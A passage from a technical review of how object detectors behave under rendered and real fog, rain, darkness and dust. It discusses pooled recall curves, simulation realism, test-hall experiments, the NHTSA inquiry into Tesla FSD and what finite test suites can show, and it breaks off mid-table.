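In Pettersen and Zhu's fog tests, average confidence declined gradually. But for each image, the detector's answer changed between two consecutive fog intensities. An invented example with five pedestrians shows how both can be true.

| Fog intensity | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | found | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
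| Pedestrian B | found | found | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Pedestrian C | found | found | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Pedestrian D | found | found | found | found | missed | missed |
| Pedestrian E | found | found | found | found | found | missed |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Recall falls in a straight line, even though the detector loses each pedestrian in a single step. In general, let F(s) be the share of objects that the detector first misses at or below intensity s. If the detector never finds a lost object again at a higher intensity, pooled recall at s is 1 − F(s), so the pooled curve shows only how the failure points are distributed.

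The standard deviations in Pettersen and Zhu's results show how much smoothing this causes. Assuming a normal distribution, YOLOv11s's standard deviation of 0.275 in fog means that a step of 0.025 removes at most about 3.6 per cent of the objects, at the mean, where the curve is steepest. With Faster R-CNN's standard deviation of 0.038 under shadow, the same step would remove about a quarter of them. The steepness of a pooled curve therefore depends on how alike the objects are, so it reveals little about how abruptly each one disappears.

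Pooling can also hide objects that the detector finds again after missing them, since each one can offset another that it loses. A smooth pooled curve of recall, F1 or mAP can occur whether detection of each object declines steadily, switches once between detected and missed, or comes and goes.

### Drones in ten densities of fog

Pooled curves can be steep as well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* tests a YOLOv5m model that detects small drones from the ground, often against the sky. The researchers trained it three times on clear footage and tested it on 91 video sequences, in clear air and at ten fog densities (β) from 0.05 to 0.14. They also trained a second version on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The table shows mAP@50:95 at some of these densities. Its middle row gives the values that would fall on a straight line from the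 clear result to the result in the thickest fog.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.567 | 0.373 | 0.188 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| Straight line between the ends | 0.567 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.217 | 0.139 | 0.022 |
| Trained on clear and foggy images | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.463 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.093 |

A straight line between the scores in clear air and heavy fog would give the right score at 0.05, by luck, but would overestimate the score at 0.09 by a factor of about 2.5. About 70 per cent of the total loss had occurred by 0.07 and over 90 per cent by 0.10. The paper concludes that results from these two conditions cannot be interpolated to the densities between them, and its numbers support this.

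The results give weaker support to the paper's claim that the steepest drop comes at the onset of fog. The first step in β, from 0 to 0.05, is five times as wide as the later ones. The detector lost about 0.04 per 0.01 of β in that step, compared with 0.095 and 0.090 in the next two. No test used a β between 0 and 0.05, so the shape of the curve there is unknown.

Calling the lower densities "light" is also misleading. The footage came without distances, so the fog software gave every pixel an invented one, greatest at the centre of the frame and shrinking towards the edges. For a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the formula gives the centre a distance of 43.8. At β = 0.05, the fog there lets through exp(−0.05 × 43.8), or 11 per cent, of the light from the scene. At 0.14 it lets through 0.2 per cent, which reduces even the difference between pure black and pure white to about half a brightness level,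 too little for an ordinary image file to record. In the heaviest fog, then, the picture no longer shows a drone at the centre of the frame.

To check whether this odd geometry caused the collapse, the researchers repeated the test with fog of uniform thickness. The score was higher at every density, falling from 0.492 to 0.114, but the curve had a similar shape. The detector trained partly on fog also had a steep section, but at much higher densities. Its score fell most per step between densities of 0.11 and 0.14. Where performance collapses therefore depends on the detector as well as the fog, so a tester can't assume that two detectors will collapse at the same density.

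The detector still placed its boxes well on the drones it found. Their average IoU with the true boxes stayed near 0.75 at all ten densities, while recall fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 at β = 0.07. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) likewise reports that recall fell much more sharply than precision as fog thickened. In the anti-drone paper's series of pictures of one drone, the detector found it at β = 0.05 and 0.06, with falling confidence, and missed it at every density from 0.07 up.

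### Darkness, smoke and dust over search areas

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that search drone photographs for missing people. They applied nine effects, each at three strengths, to two photo collections: HERIDAL, taken from high above wilderness, and SARD, taken lower down with actors posing as casualties. They chose each detector's score threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a rescue team would have to.

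Darkness reduced detection the most. At the strongest setting, with 4.5 per cent of the original light left, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and the transformer RT-DETR found nobody in either collection. With a third of the light left, RT-DETR's recall on HERIDAL had already fallen from 0.792 to zero, while Faster R-CNN still found 45 per cent of the people in the same pictures, so the pictures still held enough information to find many of them. A lower confidence threshold would not have solved this for RT-DETR, because its mAP@50, which covers all confidence thresholds, fell from 0.835 to 0.001.

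Three strengths are too few to locate where detection fails. RT-DETR found four in five people in full light and none at a third of that light, but the tests can't show whether detection fell gradually or suddenly in between.

Two conditions with almost the same measured contrast can lie on opposite sides of a performance boundary, which matters for how testers define intensity. At the strongest setting, smoke and dust left contrasts of 0.048 and 0.049 in the pictures, on the same scale, but YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of the people in SARD through the smoke and 6 per cent through the dust. The rendered dust was brown instead of grey, had a different spatial pattern and added coarse grain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences mattered.

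As with the drones, the boxes that the detector still drew mostly stayed on target. On SARD, a measure of how well they kept their position (1 means no change) never fell below 0.77, even where recall was close to zero. Vinaykumar and Kamasani take this as a practical warning, because an operator can notice a misplaced box but cannot tell from a frame without boxes whether the area is empty or the detector has stopped working.

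### Do lost objects come back?

None of these experiments measured whether a detector that misses an object in light weather can detect it again in heavier weather. Pettersen and Zhu stopped at the first failure, and the drone and rescue studies report mainly pooled scores. The drone that went undetected at β = 0.07 stayed undetected in heavier weather, but this is a single example.

In *GSRAIN*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) rebuilt real driving scenes as 3D models and added rain of up to 13 millimetres an hour, with drop sizes and speeds fitted to measured rainfall. They report that the rain's effect on performance depended on the scene. A difference between scenes doesn't show whether any single object was lost and regained.

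The clearest losses and recoveries come from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, where the changing quantity was distance. In the simulator CARLA, a car drove towards a stop sign at 30 miles an hour while five detectors looked for the sign. The first tests combined five weather and sun settings, at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog and the height of the sun mattered most. YOLOv8's average confidence fell consistently as fog density rose from 0 to 33 and then 67 per cent.

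Confidence changed less regularly within a single approach to the sign. On a rainy night, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the five detectors' average confidence rose to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and reached 0.75 about a metre later. A single detector could have caused the dip, because if its score fell from 0.65 to zero, the average of the five would fall by 0.13. Confidence swung more widely in clear weather when the stop sign's colours and texture were altered.

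A real test car gave a similar result at 10 miles an hour, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. Average confidence stayed above 0.75 for most of the approach, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at roughly 10 metres, and recovered by 7 metres. If the average included all five detectors, at least four must have lost confidence at the same time, because three falling to zero could lower it by at most 0.60, and it fell by about 0.70.

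These drives show that detectors can lose and regain the same object along a continuous path. They are weak evidence about fog or rain, because moving closer also changes how much the ambulance or the person blocks the sign. The researchers write that testing all combinations of settings kept them from using finer weather steps.

There is therefore little direct evidence of non-monotonic responses to weather in single objects. Collecting more would take little work, because Pettersen and Zhu made all 41 versions of each picture in advance. Anyone with those pictures could run a detector on every version, follow each object separately, and count how many are detected again after being missed.

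### Jumps that come from the software

A sharp change in a detector's output may also mean that the software changed the picture sharply. In the clearest case, all four of Pettersen and Zhu's detectors lost confidence at the first trace of snow. In rain, average confidence also dropped steeply at intensities of about 0.4 and 0.6. Pettersen and Zhu blame the software for both patterns.

A drop shared by several detectors suggests that the rendering software is the cause but doesn't prove it. Detectors trained on similar pictures can share a real weakness, and in the rescue study three very different designs all reached zero in the same darkness. The snow case is more convincing because confidence falls at the first trace of snow and rises as more is added, so the software probably makes a large change as soon as the effect is switched on. This may partly explain the low averages for snow in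 the table above.

Faster R-CNN's results under shadow look suspicious for a different reason. It first failed at an average setting of 0.51, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so it failed at about the same setting on nearly all of the pictures, even though they showed very different scenes. Perhaps the software changes how it draws shadows near the middle of its range. Pettersen and Zhu don't discuss this, and confirming it would require looking at the rendered pictures.

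A direct check would measure how much the pixels change at each step. If they change by a similar amount each time and the detector's output still jumps, the cause is in the detector. Nominal strength can't replace this measurement. Becker and colleagues' gamma fault, for example, distorted images more at its first setting than at its second. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's benchmark includes a partial check. For eight of the nine effects, they required a measurable property such as contrast or brightness to move in the right direction from one strength to the next, on average over 20 pictures. They found no usable property for rain.

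Many effects involve chance, such as where the streaks fall or which pixels receive noise, and the *AegisBench* software makes a fresh random draw at each strength. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that an individual picture can therefore show less of an effect at a higher setting. Averaging over 20 pictures doesn't remove this variation from the individual results. If the detector misses a person at strength 1 but finds them at strength 2, it may be because a streak moved. An experiment on single objects would have to keep the random pattern fixed and change only its strength.

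Even a fixed setting can degrade some pictures more than others. The *AegisBench* software scales rain streaks and motion blur to the size of the frame, so at the top setting the blur spans 100 pixels in a HERIDAL picture and 16 in a SARD picture, although most of the people are of similar size in pixels. At the strongest rain setting, YOLOv11's recall was 0.056 on HERIDAL and 0.855 on SARD. The drone study's fog also varies with frame size, because its invented distances grow with the square root of the frame's longer side. At β = 0.05, the centre of a frame 500 pixels wide would receive 33 per cent of the light, three times as much as the centre of a 1,920-pixel frame.

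A drop in performance at the first trace of rendered snow shows that the detector is sensitive to whatever the software did to the picture. The drop is evidence about real snowfall only if real snow changes the picture in the same way.

### How closely rendered weather resembles the real thing

Halder and colleagues asked 35 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in various pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.78, their own rendered rain 0.57, and three older methods between 0.12 and 0.41. Their software leaves out wet surfaces and splashes, so it omits the reflections of headlights on a wet road. Rendered weather that looks real to people also may not affect a detector the way real weather does.

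The two studies' versions of darkness show how much renderers can differ. In Pettersen and Zhu's tests, average confidence held steady until the darkening effect reached 90 to 95 per cent of its range. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's rescue study, YOLOv11's recall on SARD fell from 0.891 to 0.184 with a third of the light left. Some of the gap arises because people seen from a drone are harder to detect than the clearest object in a dashcam frame. But Vinaykumar and Kamasani also added a blue tint and sensor noise that grows as the light falls, and they don't know whether the brightness or the noise caused the drop in recall.

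Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They filmed a road junction in Eindhoven by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, and rebuilt it in a game engine with matching light and weather. The table gives the average precision of the small detector YOLOv8n at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25.

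| Condition | Real junction | Simulated junction |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night, dry | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 |

In the real frames, nightfall lowered the detector's score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by a further 0.11. In the simulation, nightfall lowered the score by 0.19 and rain at night lowered it no further. A tester using only the simulation would have concluded that darkness was the danger and that rain at night was harmless. The real figures rest on just 60 frames per condition, and the simulation contained a different mix of cars and trucks, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Still, the relative size of the two effects was wrong in the simulation, although Fokkinga and colleagues describe it as realistic to the human eye.

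They found better agreement between real and simulated pictures when they compared different places in ordinary conditions. Across five KITTI scenes, the detectors did best on a forest road in both the real pictures and the simulated copies, and had trouble with the same scenes in both. Several averages still differed significantly, partly because the copies left out some of the cars in the real pictures. Simulation may therefore be more reliable for ranking scenes than for measuring the effect of weather, though five scenes are too few to establish that.

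Training a detector on rendered weather indirectly tests the rendering's realism, because the detector should improve in real weather if the two are alike. After Halder and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on their rendered rain, its mAP on 1,000 real rainy images rose from 10.1 to 11.6 per cent, a modest gain given that it scored 19.5 per cent on clear images before this training. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on milder darkening, which raised its recall at the strongest setting from zero to 0.188 but failed to help much on real night pictures. In 300 of these from another drone collection, the detector found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before. Those pictures showed lit city streets instead of open country, so the change of scene may explain some of the failure.

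Checking a renderer properly requires labelled pictures of real bad weather with a known intensity, and these are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that Foggy Driving, a collection of real fog scenes, has 101 images. Halder and colleagues could divide their real test pictures only into "clear" and "rainy", because weather stations report rainfall as an hourly average, which doesn't give the rate for a single frame.

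## Do the same jumps appear with real cameras and real weather?

Detectors also lose and regain objects in ordinary video, even when nothing in front of the camera changes. Showing that real weather causes such flips is harder, because researchers have to choose between control and realism. A fixed camera in front of a model street isolates the detector but covers only one scene, while a crash on a real road also depends on the rest of the car and its driver.

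### A camera watching a motionless scene

Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a network camera at stationary model cars and people and counted how many a detector found in each frame. They measured how much the count changed from one frame to the next, and the difference between the highest and lowest counts in any ten consecutive frames, both as a share of the objects present. They then removed possible causes of these changes one at a time. The table gives the largest changes for YOLOv5.

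| Set-up | Two frames | Ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent lamp | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Uncompressed frames, fluorescent lamp | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Uncompressed frames, flicker-free lamp | 8.7% | 13.0% |

A second detector, EfficientDet, still varied by up to 13.0 per cent over two frames and 14.0 per cent over ten, with no motion, compression or flicker.

These are the worst moments in each recording, so typical changes were smaller. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/23, which suggests a scene with 23 objects. If so, 8.7 per cent is a net change of two objects from one frame to the next. The count excludes any flips that cancel out.

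Paul and colleagues blame the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure time and amplification to make the video look smooth. When they lowered the camera's maximum exposure time from 1/4 of a second to 1/120, the largest two-frame change fell from 13.0 to 8.7 per cent. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a shorter exposure also changes the brightness and blur of every frame, and sensor noise varies between frames at any setting. With two other cameras filming the same scene, the largest changes were 13.1 and 4.4 per cent, a bigger difference than removing compression or flicker had made.

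If a tester takes one frame in thin fog and one in slightly thicker fog, and the detector finds a pedestrian only in the first, the thicker fog may not have caused the miss. The tester needs many frames at each density to find out whether it did.

### Neighbouring frames of ordinary video

Tung and colleagues tested four detectors on 11 tracking videos and measured consistency between consecutive frames of 83.2 to 97.1 per cent. At 30 frames a second, the higher figure means nearly one change per second for the average object, and the lower figure means about five. The changes are probably concentrated in a few marginal objects, such as distant or half-hidden people. The measure can be misleading in weather tests because a detector that finds nothing is perfectly consistent. A detector's consistency could therefore rise in thickening fog because it had stopped detecting anything.

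In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) chose one frame from each of 1,109 videos and paired it with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four reviewers checked the pairs and threw out about a fifth, mostly because the two frames looked different or had a wrong label. For each video, the researchers then scored the detector on the remaining frame it handled worst, instead of the average one.

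The mAP of three detectors fell by 12.5, 14.0 and 15.7 points. When the researchers scored only the boxes, not the class labels, mAP still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were misplacing or losing boxes as well as mislabelling them.

A worst-of-twenty measure can turn rare errors into a large drop. If each of 20 neighbouring frames had an independent 1 per cent chance of a new error, 18 per cent of the videos would contain at least one. The choice of measure also matters for classifiers. On one of the same video collections, Gu and colleagues used a less strict measure and found that the best classifiers lost about 3 per cent, while Shankar and colleagues found a median loss of 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is more relevant to a car that acts on every frame, and the 3 per cent figure to one that averages over several frames.

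All three experiments are several years old, and their detectors, including SSD, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, predate YOLO26 and RF-DETR. The experiments show that flips happen in natural video, but not how often current detectors flip. They also didn't vary the weather.

### Fog and rain in a test hall

CARISSMA, a test centre at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, can fill an indoor track with water-based fog or spray it with rain. *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions* (Hasirlioglu and Riener, 2019) reports an early experiment there with a dummy car 10 metres from a camera. Rain at 100 millimetres an hour cut the detector's score for the car from 0.89 to 0.70 and shifted the car's box by 13 pixels. The detector combined hand-designed edge features with a small classifier, a design that modern detectors have replaced.

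In *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Rothmeier and Huber (2021) tested neural detectors on a dummy car moving away from the camera. A platform carried the car 50 metres at 20 kilometres an hour, five times in clear air and five times in dense fog. The table gives the average precision of eight detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Versions marked 3x had three times as much training as those marked 1x.

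| Detector | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet-1x | 0.999 | 0.807 |
| Faster R-CNN-1x | 0.998 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN-3x | 0.992 | 0.526 |
| RetinaNet-3x | 0.997 | 0.515 |
| SSD-512 | 0.983 | 0.361 |
| YOLOv3-416 | 0.996 | 0.181 |
| SSD-300 | 0.893 | 0.080 |
| YOLOv3-spp | 0.907 | 0.068 |

Six of the eight networks scored at least 0.98 in clear air, but in fog their scores ranged from 0.181 to 0.807. The two RetinaNets differ only in training time and were nearly tied in clear air, yet the one with less training did far better in fog. Rothmeier and Huber suspect that longer training fitted the networks too closely to pictures taken in clear air. With only one network of each kind, chance differences in training could also explain part of the gap.

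This experiment varied distance instead of fog density. The proportion of light that gets through fog depends on density multiplied by distance, so a car driving away through constant fog loses contrast much as a parked car does in thickening fog. The car also looked smaller as it drove away, but it shrank equally in clear air, where the detectors kept placing accurate boxes to the end. The fog must therefore have caused most of the losses.

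SSD's average confidence started to fall around frame 60, and it detected nothing after frame 120. The other detectors' confidence started to fall around frame 100, and most kept detecting until about frame 190, with scores near zero by then. At a constant 20 kilometres an hour, frames 120 and 190 correspond to roughly 29 and 45 metres. As in the rendered fog, the boxes that the detectors still returned were mostly accurate. For every detector except YOLOv3, the IoU stayed above 0.8 as long as the detector returned a box.

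The published curves average five runs, so they hide any flips within a run, but results did vary between runs. A YOLOv3 detector found the car in every frame of one foggy run, which alone kept its five-run average from falling below 0.2. In the other four runs, it evidently lost the car or nearly lost it, although the dummy, the route and the intended fog were the same.

The fog may have varied, since a fog machine is less exact than a rendering program. Rothmeier and Huber could still see the car clearly at frame 150, about 35 metres away. At the hall's densest setting, with a visibility of 20 metres, only about 0.5 per cent of the car's light would have got through from that distance, according to the standard fog formula. The fog was probably thinner than that, or patchy.

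Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, later drove a real white Audi towards a camera in the same hall, starting 20 metres away. By day, their YOLOv5 detector's confidence was similar in dry air and in rain at 16 and 98 millimetres an hour. In fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, confidence reached that level only when the car was close. In the dark, confidence was much lower and the detector often missed the car, even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The only light in the hall then came from the car itself, so the test was harsher than conditions on most streets.

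Sezgin and colleagues also measured whole-frame contrast. It was highest in daylight fog, the worst daytime condition for the detector, because the fog spread the brightness values in that hall over a wider range while hiding the car. A tester who used whole-frame contrast to measure intensity would have ranked the conditions in the wrong order.

### From flickering confidence to a distance

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a YOLOX detector on footage from a car following another car on a highway. At close range, the detector's confidence in the car ahead stayed at 0.90 or above. Beyond about 70 metres it fluctuated, with brief drops as low as 0.24, although the car never left the picture. With a score threshold of 0.4, the car would have disappeared from the planning software's input and then reappeared.

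To account for this instability, they defined the perception characteristics distance (PCD), the farthest distance at which a detector is still reliable. They compute it in four steps.

1. For each image, they multiply the box's IoU by its confidence score. A box with an IoU of 0.75 and a score of 0.8 gets 0.6.
2. They fit a smooth curve to these values against distance, which gives the expected value at each distance.
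3. A statistical test finds the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, and they calculate a standard deviation for each stretch in between.
4. Assuming a normal distribution, they calculate the probability that the value y at distance x exceeds a chosen quality level q. The PCD is the greatest distance at which this probability is above a chosen minimum p:

PCD = max{x : P(y > q) > p}.

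Suppose the curve gives an average quality of 0.60 for a car 60 metres away, and the user requires a quality of at least 0.5 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If the standard deviation there is 0.05, the probability is 98 per cent and the detector passes. If the standard deviation is 0.15 and the average is the same, the probability is 75 per cent and the detector fails.

The definition of PCD has two weaknesses. First, scatter can lower a detector's PCD only when p is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it has no effect, and below that an erratic detector can get a longer PCD than a steady one with the same average. Second, PCD is the greatest distance that passes, so if a detector failed between 40 and 50 metres and recovered at 55, its PCD would be at least 55 metres and would not show the failure. A tester looking for non-monotonic responses would have to inspect the whole curve.

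Jiang and colleagues applied the measure to 1,231 images from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test facility where towers spray artificial rain onto the road. The images show a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres. The main text of *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres an hour, but the supplement gives nominal rates of 20 and 40, so the strength of the rain is uncertain. The table shows the sedan's PCD in metres, averaged over a range of q and p values.

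| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR had the longest distance on a clear day and by far the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP went from last to first. Daytime rain shortened Deformable DETR's distance by 45 per cent but Grounding DINO's by only 7 per cent. As in the fog hall, results in clear air did not reliably predict results in bad weather. The researchers made no recordings on a clear night, so the data can't show how much of the night-time loss came from darkness and how much from rain.

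Small differences in the table do not mean much. For the dummy pedestrian, daytime rain shortened the detection distance for four detectors but lengthened it for GLIP, from 27.4 to 34.5 metres. Rain is unlikely to have helped, so something else probably differed between the recordings. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho in all conditions, which created a halo and made it easier to see.

Grounding DINO's PCD varied smoothly with q and p in daytime, both in clear air and in rain. On rainy nights it changed abruptly, so two engineers with slightly different requirements could get very different safe distances. But the test compared only wet and dry conditions, so it can't show how abruptly a detector responds as rain gets heavier.

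### Road photographs sorted by weather

Test tracks have fewer objects and tidier backgrounds than real streets. Mahin and colleagues trained and tested five detectors on real photographs. The training images were clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, and the test images came from ACDC, which is sorted into fog, rain, snow and night. Compared with clear weather, mAP@50 fell by 50 to 63 per cent at night, 19 to 35 per cent in rain and 16 to 24 per cent in snow. In fog it fell by at most 3 per cent, and three of the detectors showed no fall.

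YOLO11m's scores for each class show why this apparently good result in fog may not contradict the results from the fog hall.

| Class | Clear mAP@50 | Fog mAP@50 | Objects in fog images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.831 | 0.826 | 2,134 |
| Bus | 0.623 | 0.693 | 23 |
| Truck | 0.634 | 0.659 | 401 |
| Person | 0.639 | 0.573 | 238 |
| Average of the four | 0.682 | 0.688 | |

YOLO11m got about 10 per cent worse at finding people in fog. Its average score still rose because it scored higher on buses and trucks in fog than in clear weather, and the average gives 23 buses the same weight as 2,134 cars. It probably scored higher on buses because those in the fog images were closer, less hidden or otherwise easier to recognise than those in the clear images, which came from other streets and cameras.

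Sorting pictures by category also discards the strength of the weather. The label "fog" can cover both a light haze and fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres. If nine tenths of the foggy pictures contained only light haze, a detector that failed completely in dense fog could still lose only a tenth of its score. Because the clear and foggy pictures show different objects, comparing them also can't show whether the detection of any one object flipped. It does show how much performance a detector trained in sunshine may lose in another setting, including in real weather.

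Mahin and colleagues also checked whether confidence scores stay accurate in bad weather. They grouped boxes by confidence and measured the average gap between a group's confidence and the share of its boxes that were correct. For YOLO11m this gap was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so by this measure its scores became slightly more reliable, even though its recall for people fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Both can happen because the gap is calculated only from the boxes the detector produces, which leaves out the people it misses. DETR's gap was much larger and grew from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

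### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and must be supervised by the driver. By the time the agency closed this stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 2.41 million vehicles are concerned. The next stage, an engineering analysis, covers 3.2 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

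The alleged defect is that FSD fails to recognise when poor visibility has degraded its cameras, and fails to warn the driver properly. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either didn't detect the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. In each of the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

If FSD tracked a vehicle and then lost it, a flip in a detector may be the reason, but NHTSA doesn't separate such cases from those in which FSD never detected the vehicle. A lost track could also have other causes, such as the software that links detections across frames. And a crash happens only if the car doesn't brake and the driver doesn't step in. The nine crashes are therefore evidence that camera-based driving can fail dangerously in glare, fog and dust, but weak evidence about how sharply a detector's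 output changes.

They don't give a failure rate either. The agency believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and its summary doesn't include how far the cars drove in poor visibility without crashing. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update to the system that detects degraded visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers airborne obstructions and light sources that the vehicle can't clear. Its request to Tesla notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. The investigation therefore concentrates on conditions other than night, although night caused the largest losses in Mahin and colleagues' photographs. Sun glare is prominent in the investigation but absent from the hall and test-road experiments above.

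When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) added six recent incidents that might be related. In July 2026 it sent Tesla questions about the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density at which Tesla measured it. It also asks how long the system takes to detect that visibility has deteriorated, and how long after that it warns the driver. If Tesla has measured these at several fog densities, its answers could provide a response curve for a system in everyday use, in real weather of known strength, which the public experiments lack.

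## What can a finite test suite show about the conditions between its tests?

If a bridge sags 5 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 10 millimetres under 20, engineers will trust it at 15 tonnes without a third test, because a sound bridge doesn't carry 20 tonnes and collapse under 15. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argued that engineers can't make the same inference about software. Parnas wrote that continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output, and the products hold "no hidden surprises". The functions that describe software are not continuous, so a small change in input can cause a large change in output.

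Parnas noted that engineers of early digital equipment could make up for this by testing every state, because there were few of them. A detector has far too many possible inputs for that. A 640 by 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has almost three million digits. The count is much smaller for one photograph under one effect. As rendered fog thickens, each value moves steadily towards the brightness of the fog and changes at most 255 times, so the photograph has at most about 313 million distinct foggy versions. A computer that tested 100 a second would finish in 36 days. With a second effect, there are again far too many versions to test.

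Jackson argues in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) that, because software isn't continuous, passing a test on one input gives no evidence of how the system will respond to a similar one.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, replied that many everyday programs are continuous. For example, if every number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. In a route planner, the length of the shortest route changes gradually as road lengths change, but the route itself can switch to different roads. A detector is similar, because its raw scores change continuously with the image but its list of boxes can change abruptly. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but they argue that random tests are more likely to reveal what a robust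 program does, because it has no isolated inputs where its output differs greatly from the output for nearby inputs.

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary on their article, offers a reason why coarse testing works in practice. Programmers prefer functions that are easy to reason about, so a program that computes the right square roots of 10, 100 and 1,000 will probably also be right for the numbers in between. That reason doesn't carry over well to detectors, because training, rather than a programmer, produced the function that relates fog to a confidence score, and it did so by rewarding correct boxes on the training images.

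Some experimental evidence supports coarse testing. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop (1993) mapped the inputs that triggered 30 known defects in two nuclear reactor shutdown programs. The inputs that triggered each defect formed connected regions rather than scattered points. But the programs were fairly simple, and many of the defects were large ones that developers had caught early. Bishop also explained how complex processing can split the inputs that trigger one internal error into many separate regions, and a network with dozens of layers seems to fit that description.

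### What passes prove on their own

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in every condition a test suite covers, x₁ to xₙ. A second detector could find the pedestrian in exactly those conditions and miss the pedestrian in all others. Both would produce the same test results, so a tester couldn't use the results to tell them apart. Without some assumption about the detector, passing any finite number of tests is compatible with failing in every untested condition.

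Continuity alone doesn't help. Say the detector gives the pedestrian a score of 0.60 at each of ten fog intensities, and the score threshold is 0.25. One score that fits these results is

0.60 − 1,000 × (distance to the nearest tested intensity),

set to zero wherever this would be negative. The curve has no jumps, and a network with enough ReLU units could produce it. Yet it stays above the threshold only within 0.00035 of a test, so the detector misses the pedestrian over at least 99.3 per cent of the range. Parnas therefore gave continuity too much credit. A continuous function can hold plenty of surprises if it is steep enough. We trust the bridge because engineers know roughly how stiff it is, and because extra weight doesn't make it sag less.

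This result concerns what is logically possible rather than what is likely. Nobody expects a real detector to work only at the tested points, and the same construction would count against the bridge too. But the result does show that any confidence about untested conditions comes from an assumption added to the test results. The useful task is to state that assumption and find evidence for it.

### Adding a limit on steepness

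A Lipschitz bound is the most direct assumption to add. Let s(x) be the pedestrian's score at condition x, let d(x, y) be the distance between two conditions, and suppose that

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y).

If the score in a test at x exceeds the threshold by a margin m, the score at y exceeds it by at least m − L × d(x, y), so the score can't fall below the threshold within a distance of m/L from x. For a score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.25, m is 0.2. If L is 4, meaning that the score changes by at most 0.04 when the intensity changes by 0.01, the safe radius is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

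Each passed test then covers a range of fog intensities 0.1 wide, so ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, cover the whole range. With several effects, the distance is the largest change in any one of them. Each test then covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so three effects need 10³ tests and five need 10⁵. The table also shows how many tests are needed with a smaller margin or a steeper detector, assuming the same margin at every test.

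| Margin m | Limit L | Safe radius | One effect | Three effects | Five effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
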